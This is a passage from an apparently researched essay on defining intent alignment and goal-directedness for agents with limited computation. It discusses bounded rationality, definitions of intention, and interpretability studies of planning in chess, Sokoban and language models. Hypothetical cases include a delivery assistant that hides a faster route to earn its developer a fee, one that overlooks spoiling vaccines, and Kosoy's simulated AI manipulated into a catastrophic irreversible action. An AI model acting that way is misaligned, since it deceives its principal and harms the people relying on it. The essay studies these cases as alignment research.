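The assistant also learns to use whatever it can predict. Suppose that on 40% of mornings all the addresses lie inside the ring road, and that a short tour exists on 90% of those mornings and 40% of the others, which gives 60% overall. A hypothesis that recommends promising on the ring-road mornings, and forecasts a reward of 0.89 there, will slightly underestimate the true average of 0.9. If the assistant's set includes this hypothesis, the assistant must eventually do as well on average. In the original units, a promise on such a morning is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35.

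The same conditions also cover the option that gives a reward only if the agent refuses it. "Take the certain 1/2 and expect 1/2" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent learns to take the certain 1/2. No contradiction arises, because the agent doesn't have to know its choice beforehand.

As with logical induction, the agent may be badly wrong on any particular morning. Oesterheld and colleagues write that it need not bet sensibly "out-of-the-box". They also say no theory could tell us the best way to use a fixed amount of computing on any given problem, such as ten hours on a particular machine. One difficulty is that the best program for a single question is the one that happens to print the right answer immediately. A standard for using limited computing well makes sense only over a range of questions, and someone has to choose that range, as with bounded optimality.

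### Aligned by whose beliefs?

These theories show that limited agents can have reasonable beliefs that fall short of what their information implies. The expected-utility reading of intent alignment therefore has to specify whose beliefs count. Suppose we call an agent aligned if its action has the highest expected utility for the principal. The probabilities in that calculation could be:

- those a *perfect reasoner* would have, given the agent's information;
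- the agent's *actual beliefs* when it acts;
- those a *competent reasoner* would reach with the same information and the same compute budget.

Four cases separate these definitions. In the first, the assistant declines to promise a round under 75 minutes, although a 73-minute tour exists.

In the second, the assistant's records show that one parcel contains vaccines for a clinic, that the vaccines spoil after an hour without cooling, that the van has no cooling, and that the proposed tour reaches the clinic after 75 minutes. The assistant could work out that its plan will ruin the vaccines just by comparing the two times, but it spends all ten seconds shortening the tour and never does so.

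A clumsier assistant proposes the same tour from the same records. It spends most of its ten seconds checking whether any parcel could be damaged, but it starts with the books and the flour and runs out of time before reaching the vaccines.

Finally, an assistant proposes a tour through its developer's depot. Any competent reasoner would still think this tour best after ten seconds, but the assistant has discovered by a lucky guess that using another depot would save 14 minutes. It doesn't mention the faster option because of the fee.

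| Case | Perfect reasoner | Actual beliefs | Competent reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines a promise it could have kept | not aligned | aligned | aligned |
| Never considers the vaccines | not aligned | aligned | not aligned |
| Checks for harm, but in a poor order | not aligned | aligned | not aligned |
| Knows of a better tour and hides it | not aligned | not aligned | aligned |

The perfect-reasoner definition gives the wrong result for the promise, because it puts an assistant at fault for failing to do in ten seconds what takes a faster computer all night. The proposal to judge an AI by what it would do with infinite computing power has a similar flaw.

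The competent-reasoner definition produces the worst error in the table, because an assistant that knowingly gives the shop a longer tour satisfies it. The clumsy assistant wrongly fails it, since that assistant lacks only ability and Christiano's definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* concerns motives. The competent-reasoner definition is also hard to apply, because the theories above do not specify what a competent reasoner would believe after ten seconds.

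Judging agents by their actual beliefs gives the most plausible answers overall, and it fits Christiano's remark that an aligned assistant may fail to recognize a bad side effect. It works less well for the assistant that never considers the vaccines, because it lets an agent avoid counting as misaligned by not thinking about the harm it does. Christiano expects more of an aligned AI, including that it try to find out what its principal wants. An assistant trying to serve the shop would presumably also make some effort to find out whether its plan will ruin the cargo.

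Each definition classifies the two vaccine cases the same way, whatever probabilities are chosen, because both assistants have the same records, ten seconds, final beliefs and tour. They differ only in how they used their time, so a definition that separates them has to take into account what each assistant chose to think about and whether a missed conclusion served someone else's interest.

For some purposes, the shop may not need to distinguish the clumsy assistant from the one that never checks. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify handing decisions to an AI system. A shop deciding whether to let either assistant plan tomorrow's round risks losing the same vaccines in both cases. The difference matters more when the shop decides what to fix, since a better order of checking would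 help the clumsy assistant but not the one that never checks.

### Good intentions and a bad prior

In all four cases, the assistant's information was accurate, and any problem came from how the assistant used it. An agent can also reason well from bad starting assumptions. Vanessa Kosoy raised this objection in a comment on Christiano's post, arguing that a well-intentioned agent could make mistakes that take the form of sophisticated, catastrophic plans.

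In her example, an AI called Alpha is trying to help its user, and a hostile superintelligence called Beta runs simulations of worlds like Alpha's. Alpha can't tell by looking whether it is in a simulation, but its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, may give a lot of weight to that hypothesis. Beta can then arrange the simulations so that some irreversible action appears to be what the user wants. The real Alpha, reasoning that it is probably simulated, takes that action, with disastrous results for the user.

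Alpha is aligned by the definition that uses its actual beliefs. It may also be aligned by the other two, because a perfect reasoner that started from Alpha's prior would accept the same hypothesis. Logical omniscience guarantees only that an agent draws every conclusion its assumptions support, so better reasoning might lead Alpha to the catastrophic conclusion sooner.

Rohin Shah agreed that this could happen in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if developers had trained Alpha to accept correction. He said it would be hard to call Alpha intent aligned if it could predict that the user would forbid the action. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because the user in Beta's simulation would approve. The real user might also approve, after being manipulated.

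Kosoy preferred to look for mathematical guarantees that limit how badly an agent can do, judged by the user's beliefs. Shah asked why Alpha's mistake would not defeat those guarantees too. Kosoy replied that they would require a suitable prior, under which some actions, such as doing nothing or asking the user carefully restricted questions, are safe in the short term. A hypothesis that led Alpha to act without consulting the user would fall outside that prior. She accepted that intent alignment might also work with the right prior, but said that its success would then depend entirely on the assumptions about the prior. Shah thought the same was true of her approach.

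Their remaining disagreement was about priorities. Shah saw no argument that the simulation scenario was very likely. He thought the first highly capable systems might never think about simulations, and that it might be impossible to construct a hypothesis convincing enough to mislead them. He considered it more likely that a system would pursue something other than what people want. He suggested that intent alignment might reduce the overall risk from 10% to 3%, and that researchers could then work on priors to bring it down to 1%, though he said he had made these figures up. Kosoy responded that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is severe and takes a long time to solve. She knew of no standard tools for this one, and people had worked on it for some time without finding an easy solution.

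Shah compared the choice to predicting whether 21 coin flips will produce more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip 1% of the time. Another is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being ready. The unreliable machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, and the perfect one about 75%, counting a random guess when it isn't ready. The comparison supports Shah's view if errors in an agent's reasoning are as independent as errors about separate coins. Kosoy worried about a single flaw that misleads the agent systematically, which would cause errors that do not mostly cancel out.

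In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy has since suggested a more specific remedy, an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses from the start. She thinks developers might in principle build it with the help of *metacosmology*, which here includes the study of who might be running simulations and why, but she warns that this could be very difficult in practice.

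## Whether a program selected for its results has intentions

In Kosoy's example, Alpha has beliefs, draws conclusions from them and intends to help its user. A program selected only for its results may have no beliefs, inferences or intentions. Even a boundedly optimal program could be a tangle of shortcuts in which no part represents the shop, its wishes or the alternatives to a tour. It is then unclear what we would add by saying that the program is trying to do what the shop wants.

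### A table of finished tours

Suppose the shop has only 15 customers and visits 12 of them each day, and driving times never vary. The developer works out the best tour for each of the 455 possible lists of stops in advance and stores them all in a table, so the assistant only has to find the right entry and print it. Because it gives the best tour almost at once, no other program on the machine can do better, so it is boundedly optimal. But it doesn't compare tours or store a goal. If the developer had filled the table with the longest tours, the assistant would print those in the same way.

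In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a far larger table to argue that behavior alone does not make a system intelligent, because intelligence also depends on the information processing that produces the behavior. McDermott (2013) quotes Block's design in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Programmers store every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party comes across as sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin the same way, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

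The same argument seems to apply to trying. If we judge the delivery table by its tours, "it is trying to serve the shop" means only that it scores well, which we already knew. The table itself consists of 455 entries, and nothing in it fits the word "trying."

One reply is that such tables are usually too big. If the shop's 12 deliveries could go to any of 200 addresses, the table would need about six billion billion entries. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot make a similar point about Block's machine, and that Dowe and Hajek would require a program to be small enough that it has to compress its information about the world. This doesn't affect Block's argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary machine is enough for that. Bounded optimality covers only programs that fit on a real machine, so size rules out the larger table, but not a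 compact program made up of tangled shortcuts.

McDermott replies that the table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program. For example, we could take a planner that searches for short tours, run it on all 455 lists, store the answers and delete the search. If we were happy to say that the planner was trying to find short tours, it is hard to say at which step that aim disappeared. McDermott thinks that nobody can rule out the same history for a conversation table, and that if it has that history, we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original program.

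If a road closes, however, the planner can find a new tour, while the delivery table keeps printing the old one. Block's table doesn't have this limitation because it contains an answer to everything a judge could type within the hour.

This difference is also the best reason to keep talking about trying. A score covers only the mornings the designer chose. Of the two programs that tied for first, one always reloads at the developer's depot and the other looks up the highest fee. If that fee moves to a depot across town, the second program follows it and the first does not. Nobody could predict this from their scores, but someone who knew what each program was after could. (Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, similarly argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, and not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.) This reason for talking about trying holds only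 if there is a principled way to identify what a program is after.

### Plans that save thinking

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory on which agents have intentions because their capacity to reason is limited. An intention, on this view, is part of a plan that the agent has settled on and does not normally reopen. An agent that could think instantly and without using any resources might choose afresh at every moment, but a limited agent can't, so it settles some questions and uses its time to think about the rest. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack applied the theory to AI agents with limited resources.

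Suppose the van's assistant settles on the northern depot after three seconds. In the remaining seven, it can simulate 7,000 tours through that depot. If it reconsidered the depot after every tour, and reconsidering took as long as simulating, it could simulate only 3,500. By committing, it may miss a better tour through another depot, but the commitment is probably worthwhile if the assistant still responds to news that the northern depot has closed.

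Commitment also appears in formal definitions of intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarizes one that Cohen and Levesque published in 1990. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it has and stays committed to a plan that it justifiably believes will bring the result about.

However, some programs never store a plan. Imagine one that tells the driver only the next stop, always the nearest customer not yet visited. It settles nothing about later stops, so it has no intentions in Bratman's sense, but it might still send the van to the nearest customer in order to save driving. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the intention with which an agent acts from its intentions for the future. Bratman's theory explains the second kind well, but the lack of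 a stored plan does not show that a program acts without an aim.

Ward and colleagues account for commitment by treating the agent as choosing a whole policy, which also fixes its later actions. This makes the nearest-customer program fully committed, but only because it cannot reconsider anything. Committing to a decision saves thinking only if the agent could otherwise have reconsidered it.

Another option is to look for signs of commitment in observable behavior alone. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose five measures of intentional action that work this way. One, which they call memory, is how much information an agent's past actions carry about its present one. They expect it to be high in a committed agent even when the agent's surroundings are a poor guide to what it will do. But a tram that circles 12 stops forever gets the highest possible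 score for 12 options, about 3.6 bits, because each stop determines the next. Pandžić and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough.

### Treating a system as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the *intentional stance* as predicting what a thing will do by interpreting it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). The alternative is to predict it from its physical workings. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as simple as the rule "switch on the heating when it is colder than that".

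*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets Dennett as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals, only better and worse ways to model it. On this view, the table of 455 tours has a goal because "it prints the shortest tour" predicts every entry and is much shorter than the table.

One objection is that almost any behavior fits some goal. For any program, we can define a utility function that is 1 for exactly what the program does and 0 for everything else. The program then maximizes utility perfectly, even if it prints random letters. We can also explain its behavior with strange beliefs, such as an expectation of disaster if it prints anything else. The intentional stance therefore needs some penalty for contrived goals and beliefs.

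### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy's answer is to ask how hard it would be to serve a goal as well by chance. For a program $G$ and a utility function $U$, her measure is

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big]$$

Here $G^*$ is the policy that $G$ produces, $\pi$ is a policy drawn at random from the distribution $\xi$, and $\lceil G \rceil$ identifies the program whose policy we replace. The probability is the chance that a random policy in $G$'s place would do at least as well according to $U$. Each time that chance halves, the score rises by one bit.

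For a single morning, we can let the random policy pick any of the 1,916,006,400 tours with equal probability. If an assistant simulates 10,000 random tours and proposes the shortest, typically about one random tour in 10,000 will do as well, which gives the assistant about 13 bits for the goal of short driving. A perfect assistant would get about 31 bits if exactly one tour is best, but an assistant doesn't have to be optimal to get credit for an aim. If the proposed tour uses the developer's depot, one random tour in four does as well at earning the fee, so that goal gets only 2 bits.

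Equal probabilities give habits too high a score over longer periods. A program that reloads at the same depot on 1,000 mornings would get 2,000 bits for the goal of using that depot. Kosoy therefore makes simple policies more likely in $\xi$, so "always use this depot" comes up fairly often by chance and the score stays low.

She also penalizes complicated goals. The probability that $G$ has goal $U$ is proportional to $2^{g(G \mid U) - K(U)}$, where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. This penalty keeps the contrived utility function from getting much credit. If the shortest description of $G$'s policy takes $k$ bits, that policy is drawn with a probability of roughly $2^{-k}$, so $g$ can't be much more than $k$. A goal that rewards exactly $G$'s behavior has to specify that behavior, which also takes about $k$ bits, so $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$ can't be much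 more than zero. A goal gets substantial credit only if it is much simpler than the policy it explains.

Counting length alone still undervalues the table of tours. Its 455 entries take about 14,000 bits to store, but a short program that lists every tour and picks the shortest prints the same answers, and it is barely longer than a statement of the goal. In another version of the measure, Kosoy also charges for computation. If each doubling of running time costs one bit, searching 1.9 billion tours costs about 31 bits, the same as storing one finished tour. A policy then gets credit for the work needed to derive it from the goal, whether the program does that work on the day or someone did it beforehand. (Kosoy later concluded that a version without these charges can also work, but a perfectly goal-directed policy in that version has to be uncomputable.)

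The measure compares policies, so the table gets the same score as a search program with the same outputs. Block would object to this. No program can compute $K(U)$ in general, so anyone who applies the measure has to estimate it. When a program serves two goals equally well, the measure also gives the simpler goal a higher score. If no parcel has ever needed cooling, "drive as little as possible" scores higher than "drive as little as possible without ruining the cargo", even if the developer built the assistant to do the latter.

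### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues instead compare two kinds of description of the same behavior. A *device* description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* description is a goal plus the assumption that the system mostly acts well for it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

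where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, each a possible goal. An agent takes one of the best steps toward its goal with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and slips with probability $\epsilon$, and the method averages over values of $\epsilon$. A device reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

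| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | **18.0** | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | **11.3** |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | 83.5 | **72.0** |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | **30.3** |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | **141.6** | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. The triangle that took 66 steps also counts as an agent, so something can perform poorly and still qualify. But the result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only if agents may change their goals. Otherwise its agent score is 92.1, and it counts as a device.

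A bigger problem for judging limited agents is that the method treats mistakes as random, while a program with too little time may make the same mistake every day. Suppose an assistant works for the shop but checks depots in alphabetical order and never gets past the first, which happens to be its developer's. It reloads there ten mornings in a row, although another depot would have been better each time. Suppose also that the possible goals are short driving and the developer's fee, and that a device is any fixed set of odds for choosing among the four depots. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues then give a 93% probability that the assistant is an agent, and make the fee 59,049 times as likely as short driving to be its goal. An observer could avoid this error by including "takes the first depot on the list" among the likely device descriptions, but would have to think of it first.

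The observer also needs to know the best action for every goal at every step. This is easy on a small grid and very hard for a van with 30 stops. In their most general version, Orseau and colleagues consider all computable devices and goals, which amounts to running AIXI in reverse and, like AIXI, is uncomputable. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

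### Guaranteeing an outcome

Watching more mornings of the same kind would not help the observer tell the alphabetical habit from the pursuit of the fee, because both lead to the same depot. Changing who gets the fee could show which one explains the choice. Causal definitions of intention use this idea, since they depend on whether the agent would still have reason to act as it did if some outcome were guaranteed anyway.

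For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent that performs action $a$ intends to affect a set of outcomes $O$ if, roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \le \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a', O \text{ as under } a)]$$

and no smaller set will do. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative if the outcomes in $O$ came out as they would have under $a$. The alternatives $a'$ come from a *reference set* that whoever applies the definition has to choose.

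Suppose a fee-seeking assistant values each minute of driving at −1 and the developer's fee at 20. It proposes a 94-minute tour that earns the fee, worth −74, over an 80-minute tour that doesn't, worth −80. If the developer received the fee either way, the 80-minute tour would be worth −60 and the assistant would prefer it, so it intended the fee. A loyal assistant proposes the same 94-minute tour because the only alternative it has found takes 100 minutes. It would have no reason to switch if the fee were guaranteed. If the drive would take 94 minutes whichever tour it chose, the two tours would be equally good, so it intended the short drive.

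Foreseen side effects do not count as intended, and Ward and colleagues' definition preserves this distinction. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he does not intend to destroy the car. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knowingly ruins the vaccines to save a minute does not intend to ruin them. A shop that wants an aligned assistant therefore needs more than an absence of bad intentions in this sense.

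The definition also has the strange consequence that a limited agent may intend nothing when it misses a better option. The loyal assistant knows every driving time, so if we model it as knowing everything that follows from those times, it also knows the length of the 80-minute tour it never found. If that tour is in the reference set, it is better than the 94-minute tour even with no outcome guaranteed. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality is then empty, so the assistant did not intend even a short drive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, and they acknowledge that real agents lack complete probabilities and utilities and would need considerable computation to construct them.

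The definition can fit a limited reasoner if the reference set includes only the tours the assistant examined, with the lengths it had worked out. The loyal assistant then intends a short drive again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already allow small reference sets, partly to save computation. But to apply this version, the shop would have to know which tours the assistant examined, and it sees only the tour it receives.

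Ward and colleagues' main definition uses a similar inequality, so it needs the same adjustment. They designed it to fix a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which says that the particular result an agent intends is the best one it considers possible, even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a video app earns utility whenever someone watches, and users sometimes fall asleep with it running. If users falling asleep is the best result for the app, then under that definition the app intends it, although it can do nothing to cause it. Ward and colleagues count only results that the agent's choice brings about, as the agent understands the situation.

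They also give a behavioral definition of intention that requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs or utilities. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was a reason for its original behavior. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it kept heading right, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

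A test on OpenAI's GPT-4 was harder to interpret. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If the first explanation is right, the added statement gave the model a conclusion it had not drawn itself.

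Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral definition agrees with their main one if the agent changes its behavior only for a strict gain and is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximizes expected utility after every possible change to its situation. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but conclude that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption. The van's assistant certainly doesn't fit it. The assistant might overlook a notice that the fee is now guaranteed, and so appear indifferent to a fee it was pursuing. Or it might spend two of its ten seconds reading the notice and propose a different tour because it ran out of time.

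The behavioral definition distinguishes the table of 455 tours from the search that filled it. If every tour were guaranteed to take 94 minutes, a search program given this information would have no basis for choosing among them and might print the first on its list. The table would still print the same tour as before, so by this test it has no intentions.

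## Whether trained policies without explicit search try to achieve goals

The table of 455 tours can only repeat answers that a search program worked out earlier. Most neural networks also produce answers without running a search that a programmer wrote, but they can handle cases that never came up in training. Whether such a network can be trying to do something may depend on what it computes before it answers, which researchers have begun to study by looking inside networks.

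### Search and stored answers

A search program generates options when it has to act, works out where they lead and picks the best. The chess engine Stockfish works this way. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes its method as classical search combined with a function that scores positions. An *amortized policy* instead answers from patterns stored during training, without searching through options when it acts. The term comes from accounting, where a large cost paid once is spread over many later uses.

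Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess search program Stockfish to train an amortized policy. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds assessing each legal move in each position from 10 million Lichess games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. This would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. Their largest network has 270 million parameters. To choose a move, it scores every legal move once and plays the one with the highest score. No part of the program steps through the opponent's possible replies.

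The table compares this network with Stockfish and with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with search. The ratings come from a tournament between the programs, and a higher rating means stronger play. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds the whole sequence of moves.

| Program | Searches when it plays? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
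| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest network also reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data. But it did not capture everything in Stockfish's search. It was rated 412 points lower, so Stockfish would be expected to score about 90% against it.

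Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate in the training data as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves away it was. In a completely won position, the network therefore rated several moves as equally good, and it could switch from one winning plan to another without carrying out either. It sometimes drew or even lost such games. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when the network rated all of them as almost certain to win.

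These results don't show how the network picks its moves. It may have learned a huge collection of rules of thumb from Stockfish's searches, or it may have learned to look ahead internally.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal look-ahead in Leela's move-choosing network, with the engine's search switched off. This network had also learned from search, because its training data included the results of searches by an earlier version. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not.

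Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called *activations*, for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues concentrated on the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply. They ran three kinds of experiment:

- They replaced the activations on that square with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, this had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.
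- They set to zero a single number that controls how much information flows from that square to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.
- They trained a *probe*, a simple model that tries to read a particular fact from the activations. It identified the future square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they used a network with random weights.

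A probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network may contain information that it never uses. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that a probe may find information about the future only because that information helps with the current prediction. The other two experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the network's choice by interfering with what it had computed about a later move.

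This is look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues would call it search only if the network compared several lines of play. They followed one line and did not test for such comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

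In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified the internal features of a newer Leela network that most influenced each candidate move. For the two most probable moves in a position, these features overlapped by only 7% on average. In one position with an immediate checkmate, the researchers copied a feature so that the network treated the checkmating square as defended by an enemy rook, and the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network therefore seems to assess different moves side by side, using facts about what each would achieve. However, some of this separation may result from the network's design, because the network calculates each move's final score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

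A network can also find the right move internally and play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the network studied by Jenner and colleagues and read off the move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it played.

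A person who saw a checkmate and played a quiet move instead would not seem to be trying to win. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has a learned preference for safe moves that helps it in most games but leads it to the wrong move in these puzzles. When they altered the activations to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. It then failed some puzzles it had previously solved, but solved more overall. Leela's ordinary search also found the correct moves when it had enough time.

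### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto marked targets. A careless push can leave a box stuck forever, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it performs three rounds of internal computation before every step.

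Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions mapped the network's plan. In one level, the network at first planned to push a box through a short corridor, where the box would have blocked its own way. Over the next few rounds of computation, it replaced this plan with a longer one that worked.

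*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network does this. The network extends planned paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can emerge.

To test whether the network acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the player could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally preferred the short route. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the network toward the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the network took the long route to solve 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8%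 and 4.1%.

The network thus proposes paths, discards bad ones and acts on the result. This is a form of search that nobody programmed, so a system may search even if its code contains no search procedure. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) applies the same combination of probes and interventions to networks that plan routes, the kind of task the van assistant performs.

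### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before starting a line of verse rather than when it nears the end. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, the first line of a couplet is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line.

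When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which also rhymes. When they added the concept of "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme. The planned word therefore influences the words that lead up to it. The experiment shows that the model planned toward a chosen ending, but not that it drafted several lines and compared them.

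Later work suggests that this ability varies between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined three families of openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the end of the first line could detect information about the coming rhyme, and did so better in larger models, but the strength of this effect differed considerably between families. The study treats such information as only compatible with planning, unless changing it also changes the output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* cites 2026 work by Ma and Rui in which the effects of changing a future rhyme depended on the model and on where the researchers intervened.

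### Three tests of trying

Looking inside a network can show how it reaches an answer, but we also need to know whether its behavior follows a goal when circumstances change. Three tests check this without requiring the network to have a search procedure.

The first test is *devaluation*, which makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the behavior that produced it stops. Psychologists developed it to study habits in animals. Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced no food, so they could not learn from new results. Rats with moderate training pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing as before.

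Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw. A programmer could change how Stockfish scores stalemates, and its search would then favor moves that lead to them. The network of Ruoss and colleagues takes only the position and a proposed move as input, so a programmer would have to retrain it to account for the new rule. Until then, it would keep avoiding stalemate when it was ahead.

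A *blocked-route* test closes the usual way to a goal and checks whether the system finds another. Bush and colleagues give examples in which new walls appear partway through a Sokoban level and the network forms a new plan. These examples show that the network can replan, but not how reliably. Chess networks face a milder version of the test in every game, because opponents block their plans and most games soon reach positions absent from the training data. Claude's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is similar, because the model still found a rhyme after losing its planned word. But it did not return to rhyming after the researchers added "green", so its pursuit of the rhyme was fragile.

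The third test gives the system more computation. Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban network stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Its plans improved, and it solved levels that it otherwise failed. The ability to benefit from extra computation appeared during training at about the same time as plans that the probes could detect. A single-pass chess network can't spend more computation on a position, although Leela's results improve when an outside search runs its network many times.

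| System | Devaluation | Blocked route | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 455 tours | fails | fails | makes no difference |
| Stockfish | passes if its scoring is updated | passes | helps |
| Single-pass chess networks | cannot receive the news | pass a mild version | only with an outside search |
| Sokoban network | not tested | passes in some examples | helps |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing rhymes | not tested | mixed | not tested |

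Devaluation and blocked-route tests are more relevant to trying than tests of extra computation, because they reveal more about what the behavior is for. Improvement with extra computation helps to show that a system is still working something out when it acts. But a program that calculates π also gets more digits right with more time, and it has no goal that it could pursue in another way. The interpretability experiments above did not include a devaluation test.

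### Where the comparing has to happen

On one view, a system tries to reach a goal only if it compares options while acting. Block's argument that intelligence depends on internal processing supports this view, and so does the contrast between Stockfish and the network trained on its estimates. Stockfish can respond to a new scoring rule because it works out the consequences of moves as it plays, whereas training has fixed the network's judgments. On this view, the Sokoban network would count as trying, but the table of tours would not.

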